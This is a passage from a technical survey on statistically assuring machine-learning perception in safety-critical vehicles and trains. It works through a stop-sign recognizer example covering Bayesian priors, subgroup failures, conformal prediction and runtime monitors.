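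Reusing a pessimistic prior would therefore have made the recognizer look almost three times as reliable as the evidence guarantees. Zhao and colleagues found that reusing a prior from either of these two questions for the other can cause this kind of error, so each question needs its own proof.

### One miss after a clean record

A single miss can undo most of the benefit of a strong prior. If a recognizer misses a sign with probability x on each approach, the chance of exactly one miss at a particular point in n approaches is x(1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹, which is very small when x is close to zero. Under the least favorable prior, the recognizer is almost perfect if it is good at all, so the miss becomes strong evidence that it is bad.

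The calculation works only if the assessor states the lowest failure probability she considers possible. For deaths per mile, Zhao and colleagues use 1 in 10¹⁵, because a tire or engine can fail even if the software is perfect. For a stop-sign recognizer, the limit might reflect signs that no camera could make out. The table shows how many approaches, including the miss, the maker needs if the assessor began 90% sure that the failure probability was at most 1 in 10,000.

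| Lowest failure probability considered possible | Approaches needed with one miss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 5,405 |
| 1 in 1 million | 7,660 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 14,557 |
| 0 | no number is enough |

All of these exceed the 4,742 approaches needed without a prior. With a limit of 1 in 1 million, a miss on approach 831 would reduce the assessor's guaranteed confidence from 95% to about 2%. The drop is this severe largely because she cannot rule out that the recognizer is nearly perfect. Evidence that even the best recognizers miss a few signs in 100,000 would make the drop much smaller.

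For vehicles, the same formula raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion after one death. Zhao and colleagues also considered a vehicle that has caused 43 deaths and whose maker wants to show that it is 20% safer than human drivers. RAND's method requires about 5 billion miles, while Zhao and colleagues' method requires 79 billion even with a θ of 90%.

After a failure, the number of extra approaches needed to restore the maker's claim eventually levels off. It tends toward 1/ε, here 10,000, if the maker already has an enormous clean record and is claiming a bound only just above ε. By then, the least favorable good recognizer is one exactly at the goal, and it would miss about 1 sign in 10,000 anyway.

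### A retrained model or a new city

Makers usually respond to a missed sign by retraining the model, which restarts the count of trials. Discarding the old results entirely seems wasteful if the new version is probably at least as good, so Zhao and colleagues extend the method to give those results partial credit. The assessor states θ for the old version as before, and also states a confidence φ that the new version's failure probability is no higher than the old one's.

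The worst prior now has three parts. It gives a weight of θ + φ − 1 to both versions being exactly at the goal, and 1 − θ to both being just outside the claimed bound. The remaining 1 − φ goes to the case where the old version is almost perfect and retraining has made the new one unacceptable. Suppose the old version completed 830 approaches without a miss, θ is 90%, and the assessor rules out anything better than 1 in 1 million.

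| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further approaches without a miss needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 242 |
| 95% | 912 |
| 80% | 2,189 |

A doubt of 5% is enough to make the new version need more approaches than the old one did. Doubt has a similar effect in the vehicle example, where, after 69 million miles without a death, a new version needs another 19 million if φ is 99% and 170 million if φ is 80%. Zhao and colleagues explain this apparent paradox by noting that the assessor had strong direct evidence that the old version met its goal, but has only a comparison for the new one. If she also has good development evidence for the new version, she may do better to assess it from the beginning.

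A longer clean record for the old version reduces the number of trials the new version needs, but only up to a point. At a φ of 99%, the new version needs no trials if the old one completed between about 1,150 and 15,600 approaches, but it needs about 1,580 if the old one completed 30,000. Such a long record makes the old version look almost perfect, and the assessor's 1% doubt covers the possibility that the new version is bad even though the old one was almost perfect.

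The same mathematics applies when a company moves an unchanged vehicle to another city, with φ as the confidence that the new city is no more dangerous. The maker of a recognizer may be able to replace some of this judgment with measurements by reweighting the old results to match the new city's weather, light and signs.

A falling rate of driver takeovers would be weak evidence for a high φ. Safety drivers sometimes intervene when nothing is wrong, and they miss dangers that happen to cause no harm. They may also pay less attention as the software improves. Even if takeovers measured danger accurately, a downward trend over many updates would not show that the latest update was an improvement.

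### Records that combine misses and false alarms

Salako and Muhammad (2026) study software that makes a yes-or-no safety decision, such as whether to intervene in a vehicle's planned movement. They consider a claim that limits the combined probability of misses and false alarms, when the record includes the number of failures but not which kind each one was.

The missing detail makes no difference if the trial has no failures, but it can make a large difference if there is one. Suppose the stop-sign recognizer must decide at each junction whether there is a sign, and may miss a sign or report one that isn't there at no more than 1 junction in 1,000. Before the trial, the assessor is 90% sure that it is wrong at no more than 1 junction in 10,000. The table shows how many junctions the trial needs if the recognizer makes one error.

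| What the record shows | What the assessor can rule out | Junctions needed |
|---|---|---|
| One failure of unknown kind | A combined rate below 2 in 1 million | 6,974 |
| One miss | A rate below 1 in 1 million for either kind | 8,501 |
| One miss | Only a combined rate below 2 in 1 million | no number is enough |

In the last row, the assessor's stated beliefs allow for a good recognizer that makes false alarms but never misses a sign. The worst prior puts all her confidence in that recognizer, and the recorded miss rules it out, so her guaranteed confidence falls to zero and stays there. An assessor with the same beliefs but the less detailed record would have concluded that about 7,000 junctions were sufficient.

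For stricter targets, the difference can be large even when the assessor can set a minimum for each kind of error. In Salako and Muhammad's example, a safety monitor has a target of about 1 error in 9 billion decisions. If it fails once after some 900 billion correct decisions, it would need about 10 trillion more, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor would calculate from the record without error types.

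The loss of all confidence is partly due to weak prior beliefs. Few engineers would expect a recognizer never to miss a sign. Salako and Muhammad suggest ruling out such perfection with evidence from comparable systems, such as an evaluation of 16 leading pedestrian detectors in which errors persisted across six datasets. But an assessor who sees only a total might never notice that her conclusion depended on whether a perfect recognizer was possible.

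If nobody can find out which failures were misses and which were false alarms, she can calculate her confidence for every possible split and report the lowest. Two failures could be two misses, two false alarms or one of each, so she would make three calculations. It would be simpler for the stop-sign maker to record the type of every error from the start.

### Where the prior confidence could come from

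Although the conservative method protects the assessor from assumptions she did not make, her result will still be too confident if she sets θ too high. Suppose she sets θ at 90% when her evidence justifies only 50%. After 830 approaches without a miss, she would report 95% confidence, although her evidence guarantees only 68%.

Zhao and colleagues would derive θ from the fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks and turned out, after long use, to be as good as intended. The assessor would lower this fraction somewhat to allow for doubtful data, and might raise it after successful simulations. The maker's record of ten successful earlier recognizers would leave her about 74% sure that the new one is as good as intended. The trial would then need 2,109 approaches without a miss, nearly 900 fewer than it otherwise would.

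However, all ten earlier recognizers would have to have met the goal of 1 miss in 10,000 approaches, not just the claim of 1 in 1,000. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 approaches without a miss for each recognizer. No maker would run 300,000 approaches to save 900, but one whose earlier recognizers are already in customers' vehicles might have the data.

Expert judgment is the usual alternative. Salako and Muhammad recommend formal interviews in which experts consider possible outcomes and say how much each would surprise them. Analysts used formal methods of this kind in American nuclear risk assessments when they could not get a probability from experiments and analysis. The interviews make a judgment open to inspection and less prone to bias, but they don't uncover a true prior because none exists.

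If experts disagree about θ, the assessor can repeat the calculation with each expert's value. For the stop-sign claim, the required number of approaches is 1,731 if θ is 80% and 215 if it is 94%. Experts could easily differ by that much, so a maker that reports only the result for 94% would hide an important source of uncertainty.

### The dispute over numerical confidence

Some safety researchers doubt that anyone should put a number on confidence in an assurance argument. In a review for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve techniques for doing this. Most calculate confidence in the main claim from judgments about the evidence and sub-claims below it. Graydon and Holloway found examples in which nine of the twelve gave implausible results.

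In one example, Graydon and Holloway examined an argument that engineers had dealt with 21 hazards. When they replaced good evidence about one hazard with almost worthless evidence, the calculated support for the main claim fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. When they then relabeled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, the support fell to 0.08, although the system and the evidence were the same. With another technique, reducing confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in safety only from 90% to 86%.

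They also found little evidence that the techniques work in practice. The best evidence was an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. Nobody had reliable data on how strongly a given kind of evidence supports a given claim, and they warned that people could trust precise figures more than they should. In their view, the people who propose a technique must prove it trustworthy.

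Conservative Bayesian inference was not among the twelve techniques, and the counterexamples do not affect it directly. Its output follows by proof from θ, ε and the trial results if the trials are independent and all have the same failure probability. The objection about source data does apply to θ. The researchers at City, University of London, and their coauthors claim only to have made the inference step trustworthy. They argue that the method is useful even when its answer is disappointing, because the assessor can see which belief needs better evidence.

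Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, defend a wider use of numbers. They concede that numbers can mislead and cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' concerns about cold O-rings. But words can mislead too, as when officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion.

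Their main answer to Graydon and Holloway is to change the order of work. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers resolve the defeaters and judge whether the argument is logically sound before they calculate confidence. They would reject the argument with one badly supported hazard before averaging could hide the problem, and they would also reject an argument whose hazard list is almost certainly incomplete. In less extreme cases, they multiply confidence in the sub-claims by confidence in the side claim that the list is complete, so 90% and 85% give 76.5%.

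Bloomfield and Rushby have also abandoned their earlier method for most purposes. It multiplied the confidence in all the sub-claims or added up the doubts, so the overall confidence in any large argument was very low, whatever its structure. Their new method depends on how the sub-claims are related. If they cover separate hazards, it takes a risk-weighted average of the confidence in them. If two independent kinds of evidence support the same claim, it multiplies the doubts. For example, 95% confidence from testing and 90% from program analysis leave a doubt of 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%.

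Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing on relabeling hazards. Suppose one sub-claim has 95% confidence and another has 50%, for an unweighted average of 72.5%. If the engineer splits the stronger one into ten parts, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. They call this example contrived, because sub-claims normally follow natural divisions. Weighting by risk is a better answer, since the ten parts together would keep the original sub-claim's half of the weight and the average would stay at 72.5%. The assessor would still have to justify the weights.

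The stop-sign maker should not combine its development evidence and trial results by multiplying the doubts they leave. Multiplying the 30% doubt from development by the 5% doubt from 2,995 successful approaches gives 1.5%, or 98.5% confidence, but the 5% is not the probability that this recognizer is bad. Conservative Bayesian inference gives 97% confidence if the assessor was initially 70% confident in a failure rate no higher than 1 in 10,000, and only 70% if that initial confidence was in a rate no higher than 1 in 1,000. A labeling mistake common to development and the trial would also make the two doubts dependent.

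Bloomfield and Rushby's framework allows for this distinction. When the claim itself contains a failure probability, they keep the reliability calculation inside the argument and assess confidence in the rest of the argument separately. They also give a way of estimating what an error in the argument would cost. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the argument is right, in which case the recognizer misses 1 sign in 1,000, and thinks it would miss 1 in 100 otherwise. The overall risk is then

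0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0019,

almost twice the permitted rate.

Practitioners remain skeptical. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence. The paper still uses the method, mainly to compare arguments, and leaves open whether the figures are worth the effort.

The maker of the stop-sign recognizer can settle much of the dispute by driving more. After its 2,995 approaches without a miss, any assessor who began at least 56% sure that the miss rate was no higher than 1 in 10,000 would be 95% confident that it was no higher than 1 in 1,000. An assessor who began only 10% sure would need 5,710 approaches without a miss to reach the same confidence, which would take one vehicle about 57 days at 100 approaches a day.

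## Looking for rare failures and bounding how often they occur

More random driving can settle a dispute about the overall miss rate, but it gives little information about conditions that a test vehicle rarely encounters. Suppose that on 1 approach in 10,000, a school crossing guard is holding up the stop sign by hand, and that the recognizer misses 5% of these signs. A test vehicle that makes 100 approaches a day would encounter a hand-held sign about once every 100 days, and its recognizer would miss one about every five and a half years.

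### What a good average allows

If a condition occurs on a share w of approaches, a recognizer that meets an overall bound of 0.001 could still miss up to 0.001/w of the signs in that condition, provided it finds all the others. For night rain, which occurs on 1% of approaches, that is 10%. For any condition rarer than 1 in 1,000, the recognizer could miss every sign and still meet the overall bound.

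| How often the condition occurs | Expected encounters in 2,995 random approaches | Chance of no encounter | Miss rate that the overall bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 30 | almost 0 | up to 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 5% | up to 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 74% | up to 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03 | 97% | up to 100% |

A trial of 2,995 approaches has only about a 1.5% chance of including a hand-held sign that the recognizer misses.

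Missed hand-held signs add only 5 failures per million approaches, and the bound allows 1,000, but each of these misses is much more likely than a typical one to cause a collision. The bound came from a fault tree based on the assumption that about 1 in 50 failures to stop would lead to a collision. At a school crossing, someone is in the road almost every time. The map doesn't help either, because it can't include a sign that a person carries. Unless something else stops the vehicle, such as its pedestrian detection, those 5 misses could cause up to 5 collisions per million approaches, and the maker's target for the whole vehicle was 1.

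### Finding failures and estimating their frequency

Dong and colleagues distinguish debug testing, which tries to find as many failures as possible, from assessment testing, which estimates reliability. Suppose engineers build 500 difficult scenes and the recognizer misses the sign in 40. They can investigate these failures and try to fix them, but they cannot claim a failure probability of 8%, because they chose the scenes for their difficulty. Finding no failures would have been reassuring only to the extent that their search was good at finding weaknesses.

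In assessment testing, the maker must draw demands at random, either from all real use or from a defined part of it, such as hand-held signs. The testing gives a failure rate for the kind of use sampled, but it may reveal few failures to repair.

With weighting, as in importance sampling, one set of tests can serve both purposes. Dong and colleagues cite a method that favors inputs a model will probably get wrong but still gives an unbiased estimate of its accuracy. For example, suppose the maker has 1 million recorded approaches, and the recognizer's score flickers in 10,000 of them. Staff check 1,000 of the flickering recordings and 1,000 of the others, and find 50 misses in the first group and none in the second. Each flickering recording they checked represents 10 recordings and each of the others represents 990, so the estimated miss rate is

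(50 × 10 + 0 × 990) / 1,000,000 = 0.05%.

Targeted checks have given the staff 50 failures to study, far more than the one they could expect from 2,000 random checks. But the 95% upper bound on the overall miss rate is about 0.43%, mostly because finding no misses in 1,000 checks of steady recordings can't rule out a miss rate of a few in 1,000 among them. Getting a low bound still requires checking thousands of ordinary recordings.

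### Oversampling a rare condition

The maker can also seek out a rare condition on the road. It could send vehicles past schools when children arrive and leave, and record 1,000 approaches to hand-held signs. At a miss rate of 5%, it would expect 50 misses, compared with one such miss per 200,000 approaches in random driving. If it found 50, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate for hand-held signs would be about 6.3%.

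Oversampling also makes it practical to check a repair. If the retrained recognizer finds 299 hand-held signs in a row, that supports an upper bound of 1 miss in 100 for that condition. Without oversampling, it would take about 3 million approaches to encounter that many.

Weighted by its share of real use, the condition adds 0.0001 × 0.05 = 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000, to the overall failure probability. The targeted approaches can't be used to estimate the 0.0001 share, because the maker decided how many to include. If hand-held signs actually make up 1 approach in 2,000, their contribution is five times larger.

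As with night rain, a short log gives only a loose bound on the share of hand-held signs. If one of 10,000 random approaches is to a hand-held sign, the share could be as high as 4.7 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. But the log only has to record what kind of sign each one was, not whether the recognizer found it, and a city's list of staffed school crossings could replace some of the driving.

The targeted approaches must also resemble real ones, so staging them in an empty parking lot with a clean new sign is not enough.

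### Failures hidden in subgroups

Oversampling works only for conditions that somebody has thought of. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) shows how a good average can conceal a weak subgroup that nobody has labeled. One program had a recall of 98.1% on X-rays of 643 hip fractures, but only 90% on the 38 subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the total and about a third of the misses. With only 38 cases, the true miss rate on subtle fractures could be as high as 22%.

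A program for detecting collapsed lungs had a more dangerous weakness, because it did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured the program's performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that it gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. The AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without. A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, and 80% of the positive test images showed one. The program had apparently learned to detect the tube.

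A stop-sign recognizer could make a similar mistake. Almost every sign in its training images stands on a pole, so the recognizer might learn to rely on the pole and then miss a sign that someone is holding.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such subgroups. In the first, a specialist labels them in advance, but she can label only those she thinks of. In the second, she looks through the program's errors for a pattern. A radiologist noticed the chest drains this way, but a pattern with only a few examples is easy to overlook. In the third, software groups the images by the network's internal features and compares the groups' error rates. This worked well for collapsed lungs, where 17% of the images in the high-error group showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group. It did not work well for X-rays of bones and joints, where metal hardware appeared in 29%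 of one group and 26% of the other, although the program's accuracy on images with hardware was known to be unusual.

Developers often compare results across the categories already in their records. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises evaluating performance separately for categories such as patient group and scanner, and warns that it can differ by more than 20% between subgroups. But the records may lack the category that matters, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out. A driving log will probably include the weather and the time, but not whether each sign had a pole.

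Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, group images by their mix of fine detail and broad areas of light and dark, without using records or the network's features. Accuracy varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same sizes, sometimes nearly twice as much. They argue that a network's own features can hide this kind of problem because the network learns during training to ignore differences such as blur. Images with an unusual mix often had much worse results than the rest, but in some collections they had better ones. An unusual mix is therefore a reason to check an image, but it doesn't prove that the program will fail on it.

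### Automated searches for weak subgroups

Newer search methods are also designed to describe the weakness in words. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) present a program of the same name that uses a network that represents images and text in the same way, so it can group similar errors and find a phrase that fits them. The team created 1,235 test cases, each with a model that did badly on a known subgroup. The program identified the subgroup in 36% of the cases, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods.

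Failures are harder to find in object detectors, because a failure can depend on what is next to the object. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose situations in which the detector may fail, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person. A second model, which processes both images and text, rates how well each object in the test images fits each proposed situation. The program keeps a proposal if the detector's error rate rises with the rating.

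To test the program, three researchers defined 21 known weaknesses of common detectors. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these weaknesses and to a similar list for image segmentation. The table compares GH-ESD with HiBug2, which searches combinations of tags such as "bicycle" and "hidden".

| | HiBug2 | GH-ESD |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroups proposed | 3,666 | 102 |
| Share of proposals that matched a known weakness | 36% | 74% |
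| Share of known weaknesses found | 71% | 90% |
| Correct objects among the ten best matches for each weakness | 6.3 | 7.3 |

GH-ESD's short list is a practical advantage because people have to review every proposal. Its results also helped Zhang and colleagues improve a detector. Retraining with more emphasis on partly hidden bicycles raised the detector's average precision for bicycles from 27.2% to 33.6%, compared with 28.6% after ordinary retraining.

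These hit rates are probably higher than the program would achieve on a maker's own data. The team replaced the detectors' other errors with correct answers, so no unrelated mistakes could interfere with the searches. The team also used a language model to determine which proposals matched a known weakness.

The benchmarks also cover weaknesses much more common than the hand-held sign. In Domino's tests, a "rare" subgroup made up 1% to 10% of its class. GH-ESD skips any comparison with fewer than five objects, and its result for cars behind trees was inconclusive because there were too few examples. Collecting five hand-held signs would take about 50,000 random approaches. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, give very small subgroups a lower priority because many of them are noise. This saves reviewers time but makes a rare, dangerous weakness easier to miss.

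An unsuccessful search is more reassuring when the hit rate is higher. If the maker thinks there is a 50% chance that the recognizer has a serious weakness, and a search with a 36% hit rate finds nothing, the probability falls only to 39%. With a 90% hit rate, it would fall to 9%.

The search program selects subgroups because their results look bad, and some look bad only by chance. If HiBug2's 3,666 subgroups were all normal, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would still flag about 183 of them. The maker should treat each finding as tentative, collect new examples of the condition, and measure the miss rate on those.

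### Estimating the share of unseen kinds

However good the search, some kinds of demand may be missing from the data altogether. The maker can estimate how common they are by a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It uses the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once:

chance that the next demand is of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen once) / (demands so far).

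Suppose staff sort 10,000 random approaches into kinds and find 12 that occurred only once, such as a sign on the arm of a school bus and a sign half wrapped in plastic. By the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next random approach is of a kind not in the sample is 12/10,000, or 0.12%.

To see why this works, suppose we remove one approach at random and check whether its kind appears among the other 9,999. It does not for 12 of the 10,000 possible choices, so the next real approach should have about a 12 in 10,000 chance of being a kind not seen before.

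For the stop-sign claim, 0.12% is large because if the recognizer missed every sign of a new kind, those misses alone would exceed the bound of 0.1%. The recognizer might well find most of these signs, but the maker has no tests to show this.

The estimate is not a 95% bound. To get one, the maker can stop adding to its list of kinds and then drive another 10,000 random approaches. If 12 of them fit no kind on the list, the upper bound on the share of unlisted approaches is 0.19%. If all of them fit a listed kind, the bound is 0.03%. In that case, the maker could assume that the recognizer fails on all unlisted kinds, as Kläs and colleagues do for use outside the operating domain, and would still have 0.07% left for misses on the listed kinds.

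The estimate depends heavily on how staff define a kind. It would be 100% if they treated every approach as unique, because all 10,000 kinds would have appeared once, and zero if they distinguished only "day" from "night". As with Wiesbrock's conditions, the recognizer should do about equally well throughout each kind. The approaches must also be independent. If the test vehicle passes the same plastic-wrapped sign every morning for a week, that kind no longer counts as seen once, and the estimate is too low.

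### The coupon-collector method for driverless trains

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) propose a related way to show that a recognizer has no unseen kind of failure. They consider driverless freight trains that travel at up to 120 km/h and use cameras to detect obstacles on the track. Their target is fewer than one overlooked obstacle in 10 million hours.

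Their test borrows from the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector must buy to get every picture in a series. The "pictures" here are classes of obstacle images that the neural network treats alike. Engineers would calculate these classes from the network itself, by finding which images they can change gradually into one another without ever changing the output "obstacle". They would then draw random images from a large database of obstacles until every class had appeared at least once. If class i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of draws is

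E = ∫₀^∞ [1 − ∏ᵢ(1 − e^(−pᵢx))] dx.

With ten equally common classes, E is about 29. With an eleventh class that appears once in 10,000 draws, it rises to about 10,000, because the collector spends nearly all the time waiting for the rarest picture.

Next, the engineers suppose that there is another class of obstacle that appears with probability p_u and that the network always misses. They calculate how many times they must repeat the test to almost certainly include an obstacle from that class, then run that many tests. If the network misses nothing, they conclude with the chosen confidence that no such class exists.

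The method assumes that the engineers can calculate the classes for a real network, that the draws are independent, and that the database represents the obstacles trains will meet. If the database has no pictures of a fallen tree at night, the engineers cannot learn from any number of draws whether the network would detect one.

Gleirscher and colleagues prefer their method to counting misses, because counting takes too many images when failures are very rare. But the known classes contain only images that the network recognizes as obstacles, so collecting them all gives no direct evidence about misses. That evidence comes from the number of random draws without a miss, to which the rule of three applies. To be 95% confident of drawing a class with a p_u of 1 in 10,000, the engineers need about 30,000 draws, as they would without the coupons. Even then, they could rule out only classes at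 least that common.

Gleirscher and colleagues have not run the test. Their calculated hazard rate instead uses an assumed miss rate of 4% for each of six image-processing programs. The programs work in pairs, and a pair misses an obstacle only if both programs do, which has a probability of 0.04² = 0.0016 if they fail independently. The train keeps going only if all three pairs report a clear track. With one obstacle or badly degraded image every 12 hours, the hazard rate is

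0.0016³ / 12 ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

almost 300 times better than the target. (For one pair, the same formula gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, about twice the 6 × 10⁻⁵ in their paper.)

Rare kinds of obstacle that all six programs miss could invalidate this result. If 1 obstacle in 10,000 is of such a kind, the hazard rate is at least 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 83 times the target. The target can be met only if such obstacles make up fewer than about 1 in 830,000, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about 2.5 million random obstacle images.

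### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to each output, wide enough to contain the true value at a chosen rate. A vehicle that estimates its distance from a stop sign could use this margin to decide when to brake.

To calibrate the margin, the maker collects N new approaches with known distances, records the error of each estimate and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. If the margin is allowed to fail on a share α of approaches, its size is the error at position (N + 1)(1 − α), with the position rounded up to a whole number. With 999 approaches and an α of 5%, that is the 950th error. If that error is 2.1 meters, the vehicle adds 2.1 meters on either side of every estimate.

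If the next approach comes from the same source as the other 999, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the errors are ranked from smallest to largest. In the first 950 places, it is no larger than the 950th calibration error, so the margin holds with probability at least 95%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this is true for any model and any data distribution, although a bad model gets wide margins.

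For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the maker needs at least 999 approaches and has to use the largest error as the margin. The guarantee is still an average over all the calibration sets the maker might have collected, and there is a 37% chance that this particular margin fails more often than 1 time in 1,000. To be 95% confident that it doesn't, the maker has to use the largest error from 2,995 approaches. The reliability claim required the same number of approaches without a miss, because the calculation is the same, with an error larger than the margin in place of a miss.

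A margin can't make up for a missed sign, which has no distance estimate. The maker can count a miss as an infinite error, but if the recognizer misses even one of the 999 signs, the margin for a rate of 1 in 1,000 becomes infinite. Conformal methods for object detection have the same limitation if they only add margins to the boxes that a detector reports.

### Why the guarantee holds only on average

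A 95% margin could fail on every hand-held sign and every approach in night rain, because together these conditions account for little more than 1% of approaches. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that an exact guarantee for each individual input is impossible without assumptions about the data. Roughly, the camera never records exactly the same image twice, so the maker has no calibration errors for the image the vehicle is processing now and has to assume that errors on other images are relevant.

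A guarantee for each group of inputs is possible. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) compares a single calibration for all object classes with a separate one for each class. A single calibration could leave a detector's margins too small for stop signs if its margins for cars are generous enough to compensate.

Separate calibration needs at least 19 examples in every group for a 95% margin and 999 for a 99.9% margin. The maker would need about 10 million random approaches to encounter 999 hand-held signs, so it would have to use a targeted sample here as well.

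Conformal methods can be unreliable for small groups. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) reports tests of conformal methods that predict the course of Alzheimer's disease. One method's success rate was too low in 44% of high-risk subgroups. Another method, which calibrated each group separately, had too low a rate in 71%. In one rare group, the second method's margin shrank to a fifth of the standard width and failed to cover the patients' results. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) presents a newer method that adjusts the errors before calibration so that subgroups look more alike. Its analysis still relies on a large calibration sample and, to confirm that the margin works in a subgroup, a large test sample from that subgroup.

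The guarantee can also fail if conditions change after calibration, as *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns. A margin calibrated on summer driving may be too small in winter.

### Margins that depend on the vehicle's state

A vehicle's estimate of its distance from a sign is usually worse at 80 meters than at 20. A single error margin for the whole drive toward the sign has to cover the least accurate estimates, so it is wider than necessary near the sign. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (February 2025) proposed different margins for different states, such as positions or speeds. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, December 2025) extended the method to states with several dimensions and let the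 permitted failure rate differ between regions.

They first use some of the recorded runs to divide the possible states into regions. From each remaining run, they take the largest error in each region, and they use these errors to calibrate a margin for each region. The regions' permitted failure rates add up to α. If five regions each have a permitted failure rate of 1%, for example, α is 5%, and all the margins hold throughout a run with probability at least 95%. Using only the largest error per region from each run also avoids treating neighboring frames as independent.

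Finally, Geng and colleagues calculate every state the vehicle could reach if its errors stay within the margins. They tested the method on a simulated car that climbs a hill using camera images and on a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar. The table compares some of their best results with those of an earlier method whose margins depend on time rather than state. The target was 95%, and a smaller set of reachable states means a more precise prediction.

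| Test | Method | Runs in which all margins held | Total size of reachable sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | By state, 7 regions | 95.2% | 4.36 |
| Hill | By time | 94.2% | 5.51 |
| Racing car | By state, 9 regions | 97.5% | 2.46 m² |
| Racing car | By time | 94.6% | 2.47 m² |

The state-dependent margins clearly helped on the hill, although the calculation took 256 hours instead of 48. With only two regions, the state-dependent margins did worse than the time-dependent ones. For the racing car, the reachable sets were almost the same size, but the guaranteed distance from the wall was 21 centimeters instead of 20.

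In the hill test, Geng and colleagues blurred the camera images to imitate conditions absent from the network's training data. They used the same blur for calibration and testing, so the result shows that calibration can allow for a weakness in the network, but not that the margins would still hold if the kind of blur changed after calibration.

Their guarantee is still an average over runs. As they state it, a run that never enters a region counts as a success for that region. If the region's permitted failure rate is 1% and fewer than 1% of runs enter it, the margin could fail on every run that does without breaking the guarantee. The maker of the stop-sign recognizer could treat "near a staffed school crossing" as a separate region and calibrate the margin only on approaches that enter it, but the maker would first have to record enough of those approaches.

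## Adding warnings, monitors and further sensors

Suppose the maker finds in testing that its recognizer misses 1 stop sign in 500 approaches, twice the permitted rate, and that more training no longer helps. The maker can still change the system around the recognizer so that fewer misses are dangerous. Each change adds a claim that the maker has to justify.

| Change | New claim |
|---|---|
| Narrow the operating domain | The vehicle detects when it leaves the domain and then does something safe |
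| Flag doubtful outputs | Warnings accompany a known share of the misses, and the vehicle responds to them safely |
| Add a simpler monitor | The monitor catches dangerous errors in time and rarely fails together with the recognizer |
| Add sensors or map data | The sensors rarely miss the same sign, and the map is complete and current |

### Narrowing the operating domain

If the recognizer misses 1 sign in 2,000 by day and 1 in 200 at night, and a third of approaches are at night, it misses 1 in 500 overall. Restricting it to daylight would bring its miss rate within the bound. The maker then has to show that the vehicle does not drive itself at night. A clock and a light sensor can enforce that rule, but a ban on self-driving in heavy rain is harder to define and enforce.

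In the German example that Kläs and colleagues give, half of the use outside the domain takes place abroad, and a GPS check catches 99% of that half, or 49.5% of the total. A check like this could make the stop-sign claim supportable when 1 approach in 1,000 is outside the domain, a share that otherwise rules the claim out. It would reduce the undetected share to about 0.05%, and about 6,040 approaches without a miss would then be enough to support the claim.

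Kläs and colleagues advise against giving numerical credit to programs that try to detect unfamiliar images of any kind. An engineer can measure how often such a program raises a false alarm inside the domain, but not how often it detects images from outside, because no one can draw a representative sample of those images. They still recommend installing these programs as a last line of defense.

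### Counting only the misses without a warning

If the recognizer marks doubtful results, the vehicle can slow down, ask the driver to take over or switch to another method. A miss is then dangerous only if no warning accompanies it. If m is the miss rate and d is the share of misses that the system flags, the stop-sign claim becomes

m × (1 − d) ≤ 0.001.

With half of the misses flagged, the recognizer may miss 1 sign in 500. With 90% flagged, it may miss 1 in 100.

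The share d of misses that the system flags also needs its own lower bound. In the German example, the target is 2 misses in 1,000 images, so a test on 100,000 images produces about 200 misses, of which the system flags 85. That is 42.5%, but at the required 99.99% confidence, Kläs and colleagues can claim only that the share is at least 30%. The table shows how each step changes the upper bound on the miss rate that the test has to support.

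| Included in the calculation | With perfect labels | With 1 label in 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Use outside the domain (1 image in 2,000) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Warnings | 0.21% | 0.11% |
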